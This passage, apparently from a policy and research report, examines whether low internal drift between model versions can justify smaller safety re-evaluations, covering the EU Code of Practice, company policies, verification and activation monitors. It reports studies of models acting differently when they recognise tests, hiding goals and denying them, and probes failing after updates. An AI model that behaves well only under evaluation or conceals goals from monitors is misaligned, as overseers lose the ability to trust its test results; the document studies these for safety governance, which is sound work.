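Under a stricter rule, the team decides in advance the largest increase it would tolerate, say half a percentage point, and approves the update only if the data rule out a larger one. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The update in this example would fail it, because the team can say with 95% confidence only that the increase is below about 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues use this test in a separate pattern for systems with no agreed right answers, but it would suit model updates better than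 the test they chose for that purpose.

Parity with the previous release, like drift measured from it, can miss losses that build up over several updates. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version fixes this, but requires keeping that version available for testing.

The form of a dynamic safety case allows drift as an indicator, since drift is a number and can have a bound. Lee and colleagues' general classification of evidence includes a "mechanistic" family. But the evidence they list for the continuous-evolution pattern consists of evaluation reports, regression tests, performance indicators, incident trends and records of release approval. A developer who added a drift reading would also have to add an argument connecting it to the claim.

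### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers can sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way to comply. Its rules on re-evaluation are in the safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

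The Code still seems to be in its first version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, uses the original measures and numbering to interpret one of the Code's commitments. In July, CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported on a meeting of the signatories about putting the Code into practice. In *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm BCLP expects a review at least every two years, which would put the first in 2027 at the latest. Enforcement has moved faster. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

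Under Measure 1.2, a signatory keeps assessing its model for as long as the model exists. It runs lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". These evaluations may be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing. The Code suggests defining the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power at the time of use, or what the model can access and do, such as its tools. The signatory may use other criteria, but it has to describe and justify its choice. A drift threshold could therefore serve as a trigger point without any change to the Code.

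The signatory combines the results with what it learns from monitoring and serious incidents, then decides whether to look deeper or run the full process. In the full process, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and starts again. It can reuse evidence from earlier assessments instead of repeating the parts that are "still appropriate", but the Code does not define a test for which parts qualify.

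Measure 7.6 covers changes to a model that is already on the market. Before the original release, the signatory sent the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks were acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include serious incidents, better evaluation methods, and a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, "such as through further post-training". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its surroundings let it do. If the signatory deliberately changes the model and releases the changed version, it must finish both the updated report and the full process before that release.

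If two weeks of post-training "materially" changed the assistant's propensities, the June update must wait for the full process before launch. If not, the company may owe only a lighter-touch evaluation. That evaluation is also the company's main way to find out whether the change was material, so if it misses a material change, the company may not run the tests that would have caught it.

The Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is itself a ground for an update. A developer could list a change in the weights above a given amount as one of these conditions. No developer has to do so, but one that did could not quietly drop its drift metric as a trigger for an update.

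#### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A signatory must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will arrive within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for each identified risk, a status that is the closest thing in the Code to a waiver.

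To claim it, a developer first needs a safe reference model. The reference must have completed the full process with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was already on the market when the Code came out can also serve, even if it never went through the process. In either case the developer needs good visibility into the reference model, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions, which apply separately to each systemic risk:

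- Scenarios: the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could bring about the risk.
- Benchmarks: on light-weight but state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference. The Code allows for a negligible margin of error, and for minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
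- No known differences: the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially risen.

A developer with this status does not have to appoint independent external evaluators before release or give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards. It can skip the six-monthly report if the status covers every identified risk, and it does not have to publish a summary of the report. The developer must still do its own assessment of the model. The Code mostly waives outside scrutiny, whereas the release team in June hoped to save weeks of its own testing. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

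The benchmark condition covers only capabilities. An update that improved no capabilities but made the assistant worse at refusing harmful requests would meet it. The version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code would very probably meet it too, since the worrying change was in what the model was inclined to say. Only the "no known differences" condition covers propensities, and it depends on what the developer knows or could foresee. A company that has looked less hard will know of fewer differences. The Code's requirement of a sufficiently wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error is meant to limit this problem.

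A high drift reading might count here as reasonable grounds to suspect that the risk has risen, or at least as a reason to look for differences before declaring that none are known. A developer might also offer a low reading to support that declaration. The support would be indirect, because the condition concerns capabilities, propensities and mitigations, not the distance between two sets of weights. The developer also has to run the benchmarks whatever the reading is. The Code mentions activations only when listing the access that evaluation teams may need.

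An advocate of drift waivers could appeal to one of the Code's recitals, the introductory principles for interpreting the rest. It says that if providers can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, the innovation deserves recognition and perhaps wider use. This leaves room for a new method, but only after the provider has demonstrated that safety is equal or better.

### What the companies have written down

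METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that companies' safety policies share. The policies differ in what triggers re-evaluation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code closely because it serves as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It provides for a new risk assessment and an updated Model Report if, for example, further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities. It also provides for light-touch evaluations. One possible trigger for these is the release of an updated model, so the June update would be an obvious candidate. Another is reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed, which a high drift reading could provide. But OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run these evaluations, while the Code's signatories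 commit to running them.

The six-monthly rule also differs between the Code and OpenAI's version. The Code exempts a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version exempts one whose capabilities have not *materially* changed, and doesn't mention propensities or affordances. A model that had become misaligned without becoming more capable would therefore be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's. The omission may be an accident of summarizing, and OpenAI separately promises an update whenever the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Still, the omitted words cover the kind of change that small updates are most likely to cause.

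Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), risk analysis happens mainly at regular intervals. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models as a group and justify the grouping, but the policy does not prescribe how to measure similarity. An update no more capable than its predecessor would normally get no separate analysis before the next Risk Report. It would not necessarily go untested, since Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models.

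An older version of the policy came closer to measuring the size of a change. From October 2024, it required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because the shorter one made its teams prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. As a drift metric would, this rule used a quantity other than behaviour to decide when to test behaviour, but it tracked the compute and time that went into the model rather than the resulting change in its weights. Two weeks of post-training alone would not have required a new assessment under the 2024 rule. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 no longer contains the rule.

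Google DeepMind used another kind of rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and may have changed it since. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests are also below the critical level. For example, if the critical level were a score of 80 and nobody expected scores to rise by more than 10 points before the next round, an alert threshold of 70 would make the assumption reasonable.

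This waiver involves no measurement of the new model. It depends on a forecast of how fast capabilities can grow, and it has no bearing on propensities. The external reviewers, a team of six who spent about four person-months on the case, were also uneasy about it because developers deliberately work to improve some of the abilities that the model lacks according to the safety case, such as awareness of its own situation, to make the product more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

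#### The o1 precedent

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, is an early example of a company applying test results from one version of a model to a later one. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) for dangerous capabilities and had outside experts attack it. It then trained the model further to follow instructions and formats better. In the system card, OpenAI described these changes as incremental post-training improvements on the same base model and concluded that the earlier results still applied. It ran other tests, such as those for disallowed content and jailbreak resistance, on the released version.

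The reasoning is sensible for capabilities, because practice in formatting answers is unlikely to teach a model much about pathogens. It is weaker for propensities, which can shift after training on something unrelated. OpenAI partly addressed this by testing refusals on the released version. In effect, it waived part of the re-evaluation because of the kind of training involved, and the system card includes no measurement of how much the weights or activations changed. A measurement showing little change might have made the argument look stronger, but OpenAI would still have needed a reason to believe that small changes cannot unlock a dangerous skill or weaken a refusal.

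### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of other products sometimes approve a company's future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration allows the maker of an AI-enabled medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission for changes that follow it. The maker avoids another agency review but still has to run the tests in the plan.

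Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. But for systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

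A drift bound would fit into such a plan as one of the limits that future changes must stay within. But such plans work best for products with a narrow task. A maker of software that finds tumours in scans can say what a retrained version is for and how many tumours it must find. The makers of a general assistant can describe the next round of post-training, but they need broad tests because they cannot list everything it might affect.

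California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves more to the developer's judgment. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as its framework under this law, gives no numerical test and does not use the phrase "substantially modified". A developer could presumably name a drift metric as its criterion and then publish no new report after an update with a low reading. The low reading would then excuse the developer from disclosure, but the law would not have endorsed skipping any safety tests.

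None of these laws and policies lists low internal drift as a reason for skipping or shrinking a re-evaluation. They also don't forbid a developer from arguing that it is one, because they mostly leave the choice of method to the developer. Under the Code, a signatory that relied on an unusual method would have to record its reasons and show them to the AI Office on request. A developer that wanted to skip or shrink a re-evaluation because of low drift would therefore need to argue that low readings are good evidence that the model's safety hasn't changed, and no existing rule supplies that argument.

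## The view that low drift can justify a smaller re-evaluation

If training barely changed a well-tested model's internals, most of the test results should still hold. An argument for waiving re-evaluation on this basis needs four premises.

- Safe reference: the reference model is acceptably safe for its stated use.
- Low reading: on the reference inputs, the update's drift from the reference model, D, is below a limit ε.
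- Bridging premise: whenever D is below ε, the update's behaviour differs from the reference model's by at most some amount B, on every input that matters for safety.
- Sufficient margin: the reference model's behaviour could worsen by B and still be acceptably safe.

If all four premises are true, the update is acceptably safe too, and the team can drop the tests that would only confirm this. The team can measure D quickly and already has a safety case for the reference model, but it needs the bridging premise to get a value for B before it can check the margin.

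In the invented safety case, the March version failed to refuse 10 of 2,000 test requests, or 0.5%. Suppose the company could tolerate 1.5%, because the filter catches most of these failures. The measured rate is a full percentage point below that limit, but with only 2,000 requests, the true rate in March could plausibly have been as high as 0.9%, which leaves a margin of about 0.6 points. To waive the refusal tests, the team needs a reason to believe that no update with D below ε raises the failure rate by more than that margin.

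Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, so this is a reconstruction from existing work. Some people argue for matching the effort of evaluation to the risk, others argue for using evidence from inside models, and verification researchers have proved bounds of the form it needs for small networks. None of them recommends skipping safety tests because drift is low. The nearest published rule is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's "drift bounds", which do not specify what happens when drift is below the limit.

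### Limited testers and models that recognise tests

Some safety work takes too long to repeat for every update. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot analysis of sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, required information from hundreds of people, and produced a 60-page report on nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Anthropic's recent upgrades came about ten weeks apart, so a similar analysis that took as long would be two upgrades behind when it was finished. Later rounds would probably be faster than a pilot, but even one that took a third of the time would last for most of the gap between upgrades. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy, since replaced, that risk governance should be "proportional". Few people would disagree with that principle, but it doesn't settle whether drift is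 a good guide to risk.

If drift is a good guide to which updates are harmful, proportionality supports a modest waiver even without a bound on behaviour. In the earlier hypothetical example, 4 of the 23 updates with high readings were harmful, compared with 1 of the 77 with low readings. A week of testing is therefore about 13 times as likely to be spent on a harmful update if the team picks one with a high reading. With a fixed number of testers, the developer would catch more harm by moving some of them from low-drift updates to high-drift ones. This justifies moving testing effort, but a developer that only cuts testing to save money takes on the risk without gaining any safety.

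The argument from internal evidence is newer. Some models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When the experimenters removed the model's written reasoning about being in an evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Models don't always write this reasoning down. By examining Claude Mythos Preview's activations, Anthropic found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness in the written reasoning.

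If the June post-training made the assistant better at recognising tests, its refusal scores might improve even though it behaved worse with real users. Comparing activations could detect a change that the scores miss, because the comparison doesn't require the model to misbehave during testing.

However, Apollo Research wants access to activations so that evaluators can run better tests, and does not propose running fewer. Evaluation awareness also undermines the claim that the reference model was safe, because most of the evidence from March comes from behavioural tests. If the March version behaved well only when it was being tested, a low drift reading suggests that the June version does the same.

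### Bounds that researchers have proved

For small networks, the bridging premise can be proved. An ordinary test checks one input, whereas formal verification either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or finds a counterexample, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Differential verification applies this method to two similar networks and proves a limit on how much their outputs can differ.

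A differential verifier tracks the difference between the two networks from the start. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 0.5 in the reference network and by 0.6 in the update, and the input lies between 0 and 10. A verifier that analyses the networks separately finds outputs from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 6, so it can only bound the difference between −5 and 6. A differential verifier subtracts the weights first, so the difference is 0.1 times the input and lies between 0 and 1. For two identical copies of the reference unit, separate analysis still gives a range from −5 to 5, while the differential method gives exactly zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through the same contrast on a small network.

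In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the subtraction at every layer. If h and h′ are the activations entering a layer with weights W and W′, then

W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h

The term with h′ − h carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the term with W′ − W adds the difference from this layer's own change. *ReluDiff* (2020) showed that tracking differences this way makes verification faster and more precise, and *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds. NeuroDiff assumes the two networks have layers of the same size, so that each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. A fine-tuned model and its reference meet that condition.

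VeryDiff, the tool in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), can prove that two networks choose the same top answer whenever the reference network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Like a waiver of re-evaluation, this guarantee relies on the reference network being trustworthy. It can also be very limited. For three of the networks, it covered only inputs on which the reference network was more than 99.99999% confident. VeryDiff's speed advantage may also shrink as the two networks' weights differ more.

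*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) contains the closest formal counterpart of a drift limit. Its method gives each weight an interval and verifies every network within those intervals at once. For example, if a unit multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, its output is at most 6. If the safe limit is 7, any update that keeps the weight in that interval is safe without a new proof. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bound on the output, and if they are too wide, the proof fails.

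*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a method that reduces re-evaluation without skipping it. IVAN verifies the new network by reusing the structure of the proof for the old one. This was on average 2.4 times faster than starting again (geometric mean), and up to 43 times faster.

This work concerns networks far smaller than language models. ACAS Xu, a common benchmark, is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each. IVAN's experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) says that transformers, the design behind today's language models, "remain largely out of reach". It proves that, even for a simplified kind of transformer, deciding whether two of them accept exactly the same texts takes, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with their size. Practical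 cases may be easier, and the paper encourages others to try them.

Checking every prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification needs a domain with a compact description, such as all texts that fit a given pattern. It also rejects the shortcut of using a general limit on how much a network can amplify a difference, partly because such limits multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, the worst case would be a factor of about four billion.

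Researchers can verify that two versions of a large model are equivalent when the weights stay the same. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares different software implementations of one model. This would help a company that changes its serving software, but not one that retrains its model. For compression, *SimCert* (2026) provides only a probabilistic certificate that the smaller network behaves like the original, which may be a more realistic aim than proving equivalence.

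If the release team could prove a limit on how much the update changes the model's logits, it could also limit how much more likely harmful replies become. A language model turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose that, after any text, no logit in the updated model differs from the reference model's by more than η. Then no token's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(2η), and the probability of a given reply of T tokens can't grow by more than a factor of e^(2ηT). The same limit applies to the total probability of all harmful replies of up to T tokens, if the model samples directly from these probabilities.

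With η = 0.001 and replies of up to 500 tokens, the factor is e, or about 2.7. A failure rate of 0.5% could then rise to at most 1.4%, just under the tolerable 1.5%. But if the true rate in March was 0.9%, it could reach 2.4%, which is too high. With η = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 and the bound is useless. So a bridging premise for language models is easy to write down, but it requires extremely small differences in the logits on every text.

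### The representation stability assumption

Designers of defences against harmful fine-tuning use a looser version of the bridging premise, called the representation stability assumption. They assume that a model will keep refusing harmful requests if its activations on those requests stay close to the safety-trained model's. Vaccine, a 2024 defence, relies on this assumption. It perturbs the model's activations during safety training to make them harder for later fine-tuning to change.

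Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, examine what has to stay stable. For one layer with output y = f(Wh), where f acts on each number separately, they approximate the change in output by

Δy ≈ f′(Wh) ⊙ (WΔh + ΔW h)

Here f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The part in brackets has nearly the same two terms as the differential verifier's equation, with a small product of the two changes left out. If the slope is at most 1, the change is at most about

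‖W‖ · ‖Δh‖ + ‖ΔW‖ · ‖h‖

Suppose ‖W‖ is 2, ‖Δh‖ is 0.1, ‖ΔW‖ is 0.05 and ‖h‖ is 10. The limit is then 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and a team that looked only at the incoming activations would account for less than a third of it. Peng and colleagues conclude that limiting the change in activations is not enough, because training can leave the activations on the reference data almost unchanged while the weights move in ways that matter for other inputs. They conclude that limiting only the change in weights is also not enough, because the old weights amplify any shift in the activations that reach them.

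The argument about weights is weaker for a whole model than for a single layer. When both versions process the same prompt, the activations entering a layer can differ only if some earlier weights differ. Limiting the change in every layer's weights therefore limits the change in everything downstream, although the possible change compounds from layer to layer, which makes worst-case bounds very loose. This objection doesn't affect the argument about activations, which is still a reason against any waiver based on an activation metric alone.

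A waiver also requires a stronger link between low drift and safety than a defence does. A defence is useful if keeping drift small makes fine-tuned models safer on average, and Peng and colleagues report that constraining both weights and activations gave the lowest harmfulness scores of the methods they compared on four models. A waiver is justified only if nearly every low-drift update is safe, including updates trained without such a constraint. Only experiments can show how often low-drift updates are safe.

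### Safety arguments from interpretability

One can also look for particular mechanisms inside the model and argue that the dangerous ones are absent, instead of relying on a single distance. Most such proposals assess one model at one time, so applying them to an update takes an extra step.

The broadest argument is "trustworthiness", which holds that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires evidence that the model behaves well wherever testers can judge its behaviour, and that it will continue to do so in deployment. Interpretability could help by showing that the model is not pretending. For example, a developer might find an internal variable for the model's belief about whether it can safely misbehave, increase it, and see whether the model misbehaves. Clymer and colleagues rate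 such arguments weak to moderate in practicality and moderate in maximum strength, since the tools may be too coarse to catch every kind of dangerous reasoning. They rate formal proof as potentially strong but impractical, and know of no formal property that would complete the argument.

Clymer and colleagues' framework allows for a comparison of versions. To argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, the developer must also show that it will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. A premise about drift could meet this requirement, but the framework doesn't include one.

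Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Anthropic published in 2024, goes into more detail about one model. (ASL-4 was Anthropic's name for a planned level of safeguards for more dangerous models.) In the interpretability sketch, the developer finds "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitors them. If these features activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. To check the method, a red team trains a misaligned model and tries to get it past the monitoring. Grosse says that none of the sketches fully succeeds.

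In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find features that almost never activate in normal use. One suggestion was to learn them on the base model and hope they transfer to the safety-trained version. A reply in support of the sketch called finding such features an open problem. The June team would face a similar transfer problem with any feature found in March.

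AISI has also backed this line of research, announcing work with Apollo Research on interpretability-based evaluations for safety cases. It noted that it was unclear whether formal proofs could scale to frontier models. In the same year, researchers from both organisations helped write *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024). The paper outlines a probe to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The probe would use a direction extracted from descriptions of scheming and of honest conduct, much as researchers extract a refusal direction. The developer would have to show that a direction found in stories about others also detects the model's own scheming.

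That is hard to show without confirmed examples of scheming models, and Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field still lacks the examples needed to validate such a detector. Balesni and colleagues also state that arguments from a model's alignment assume nobody later modifies the model in a way that invalidates them, for instance by fine-tuning. On that assumption, anyone who wants to waive re-evaluation after the June update would have to show that the update did not invalidate those arguments.

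*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, comes closer to explaining why internal evidence might carry over. The team trained a model to include the word "incidentally" in its answers to physics questions and to deny having any hidden goal. Questioning did not reveal the goal without a password. The team expects strategic deception to require some internal record of the concealed truth, which a probe could read. A developer would have to show that the probe works on kinds of deception unlike those in the probe's training data.

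The team also argues that post-training rarely creates entirely new internal representations, and that suppressing old ones tends to damage the model's abilities. If this is right, probes fitted to the March version have a good chance of working on the June version, which helps the case for a waiver. But new misbehaviour would then probably reuse existing representations too, which might take only a small internal change.

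Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, propose that certification bodies compare model versions by running standard intervention tests on circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a computation. An auditor might switch off part of a refusal circuit in the March and June versions and check that refusals fail in the same way. This is better evidence than a measured distance between the versions, because it tests what the components do. To support a waiver, the auditor would also have to show that the known circuits account for the behaviour that matters and that no new route bypasses them. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that such tools do not yet scale to frontier models. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model's workings that fail under scrutiny.

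### Inputs outside the reference set

The obvious objection is that no set of reference inputs can cover everything users will type, let alone a phrase an attacker planted in the training data.

A defender of waivers can argue that a full re-evaluation has the same problem, since it also uses a finite set of prompts. A random sample also supports a statistical claim. If the team draws 1,000 conversations at random from real use and none shows drift above ε, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such conversations would. But for an assistant with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 a day with drift above ε, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random.

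A better reply combines the activations with the weights. Suppose two reference inputs give a layer the activations (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the change in the layer's weights has no effect on either. The change then has no effect on any linear combination of them, such as (3,−2,0), even if no reference input produced that activation. Checking a finite set of inputs can therefore rule out effects on infinitely many others. Peng and colleagues use this idea during training by restricting weight changes to directions that barely affect how the model processes harmful prompts it already refuses.

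The change may still have a large effect on (0,0,1), which lies outside the span of the activations the reference inputs produced. But for any new prompt, the team can measure the length of the activation's component outside that span. Multiplying this length by ‖ΔW‖ gives an upper bound on the extra effect at that layer. A developer could run this check in deployment and send prompts with a large outside component to the reference model or to closer monitoring. It could also focus its remaining tests on such prompts, so the reply supports a smaller re-evaluation better than it supports skipping re-evaluation entirely.

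Using more reference inputs leaves training less room to change the model. In a layer with 4,096 activations, any weight change would affect at least one of 4,096 independent reference inputs, so a team that allowed no such effects couldn't train the layer at all. In practice the team would have to accept small effects on many reference inputs, and these could grow in later layers.

Clymer and colleagues describe a way to test whether a method works on inputs nobody tried. Evaluators train one model that misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs and another that behaves well more consistently, and developers must tell them apart using only inputs on which both behave the same. A release team could check its drift metric the same way, with harmful and harmless updates of its own reference model, before dropping any tests because of a low reading.

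## The view that drift should trigger evaluation but never excuse it

A developer that has never tested its drift metric on known harmful and harmless updates has no grounds to skip re-evaluation when drift is low, but it may still have grounds to act when drift is high. On this view, the release team in June runs its usual tests if drift is low and adds more if it is high.

### Why the two readings deserve different weight

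If activations on the reference inputs have moved by more than the measurement noise, the June model is doing a different calculation on those inputs, and the March results describe the old one. The team can know this without knowing what the change means, but it has to check the noise. Shire and Kim (2026) ran the same Mistral-7B weights on two types of graphics processor in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, and the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers.

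A low drift reading shows only that one formula gave a small number at certain layers on certain prompts. The model may have changed in a way the formula doesn't measure, such as the rotation that leaves CKA at 1, or only on prompts outside the reference set. The number may also be weaker evidence than it looks. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) discusses a study that reported a cosine of 0.996 between refusal directions before and after compression, but not how many prompts were used to estimate them. Sampling and geometry alone can make two estimated directions agree closely, so 0.996 is evidence that the direction survived only if it is clearly higher than the cosine those effects would produce.

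The last premise is that missing a harmful update is usually worse than running an unnecessary evaluation. Drift readings therefore justify more evaluation when they are high but don't justify less when they are low.

A low reading is still some evidence that an update is harmless. If harmful updates are more common than average among high readings, they must be less common than average among low ones. In the earlier example, the rates were one in 77 for low readings and one in 20 overall. But a developer must know these rates more accurately to skip an evaluation than to trigger one, because overrating the metric lets harmful updates through in the first case and wastes some testing in the second. The view that drift should never excuse evaluation therefore depends on the metrics not having been validated well enough, and a long record of successful validation would weaken it.

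### A trigger needs a fixed minimum

Drift readings can affect evaluation without excusing any update from it only if the team runs a fixed minimum of tests on every update and adds more after a high reading. If the team ran the full re-evaluation every time, the readings would have no effect, and if it tested only after high readings, updates with low readings would skip testing entirely.

The minimum could be a frozen regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running one automatically at every change of model version and comparing the outputs with earlier baselines to find problems such as weakened refusals. *RADE* (2026) adds new inputs that differ from the old ones, and counts the requests whose outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, changes between the two versions. Suppose that, out of 2,000 requests, the June version answers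 15 that the March version refused and refuses 15 that it answered. The refusal rate is the same, but the count is 30, and the team can read those requests. *RADE* does not treat a changed outcome as a failure, since an update may change outcomes for the better.

It is hard to enforce a rule that the minimum evaluation must stay at what the team would run without the metric. A developer may gradually shrink the minimum, reasoning that the trigger will catch whatever the smaller minimum misses, and the change won't be visible in any single release decision. Fixing the minimum in the change-control procedure before adopting the metric would help. The developer also needs spare testers, because extra work on a high-drift update may otherwise take testers away from the minimum evaluation of another update.

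### Safeguards that read activations

The best practical case for using drift as a trigger comes from safeguards that depend on the model's internals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses activation monitors in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini has to compute the activations anyway, so a monitor adds very little computation. The best monitors were about as accurate as a separate language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

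The simplest kind of monitor, a linear probe, multiplies the activations h(x) by fitted weights w, adds a constant b, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T:

w · h(x) + b ≥ T

After an update, the monitor's w, b and T stay the same, but the model's activations change from h(x) to h′(x). The score changes by w · (h′(x) − h(x)), so a change at right angles to w has no effect on the monitor, however large it is. Even a small change along w can move many prompts across the threshold.

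In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often such probes fail. Three of the four monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and the fourth distinguished requests that only sound dangerous from those that are. Duan trained them on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, at six layers and with five subsamples of the training data, then froze them and ran them on updated versions of the models. Of the twelve updates, five were forms of compression and six were LoRA fine-tuning for general instructions, safety or the removal of personal data, with each adapter either kept separate or merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, here safety fine-tuning on a compressed model.

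Duan measured success by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and considered a monitor unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

| Update | Cases | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
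| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The monitor for personal data had a big drop after 57% of updates, compared with 36% for the harmful-request monitor, 21% for the high-stakes monitor, and 8% for the monitor for requests that merely sound dangerous. These percentages come from two fairly small models and a handful of training runs, so they are a poor guide to the failure rate in a large commercial model. The contrast between compression and fine-tuning is more convincing because it held in both models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also found that ordinary probes deteriorated after fine-tuning. The paper's alternative method held up better. It describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, and those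 angles stay the same if the whole activation space rotates.

In most cases the information was still in the model. When Duan retrained probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An easier repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. Of the 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which was recovering at least half of the loss. It often recovered much more. Personal-data monitors, for example, returned to an AUC of about 0.86, roughly where they had started.

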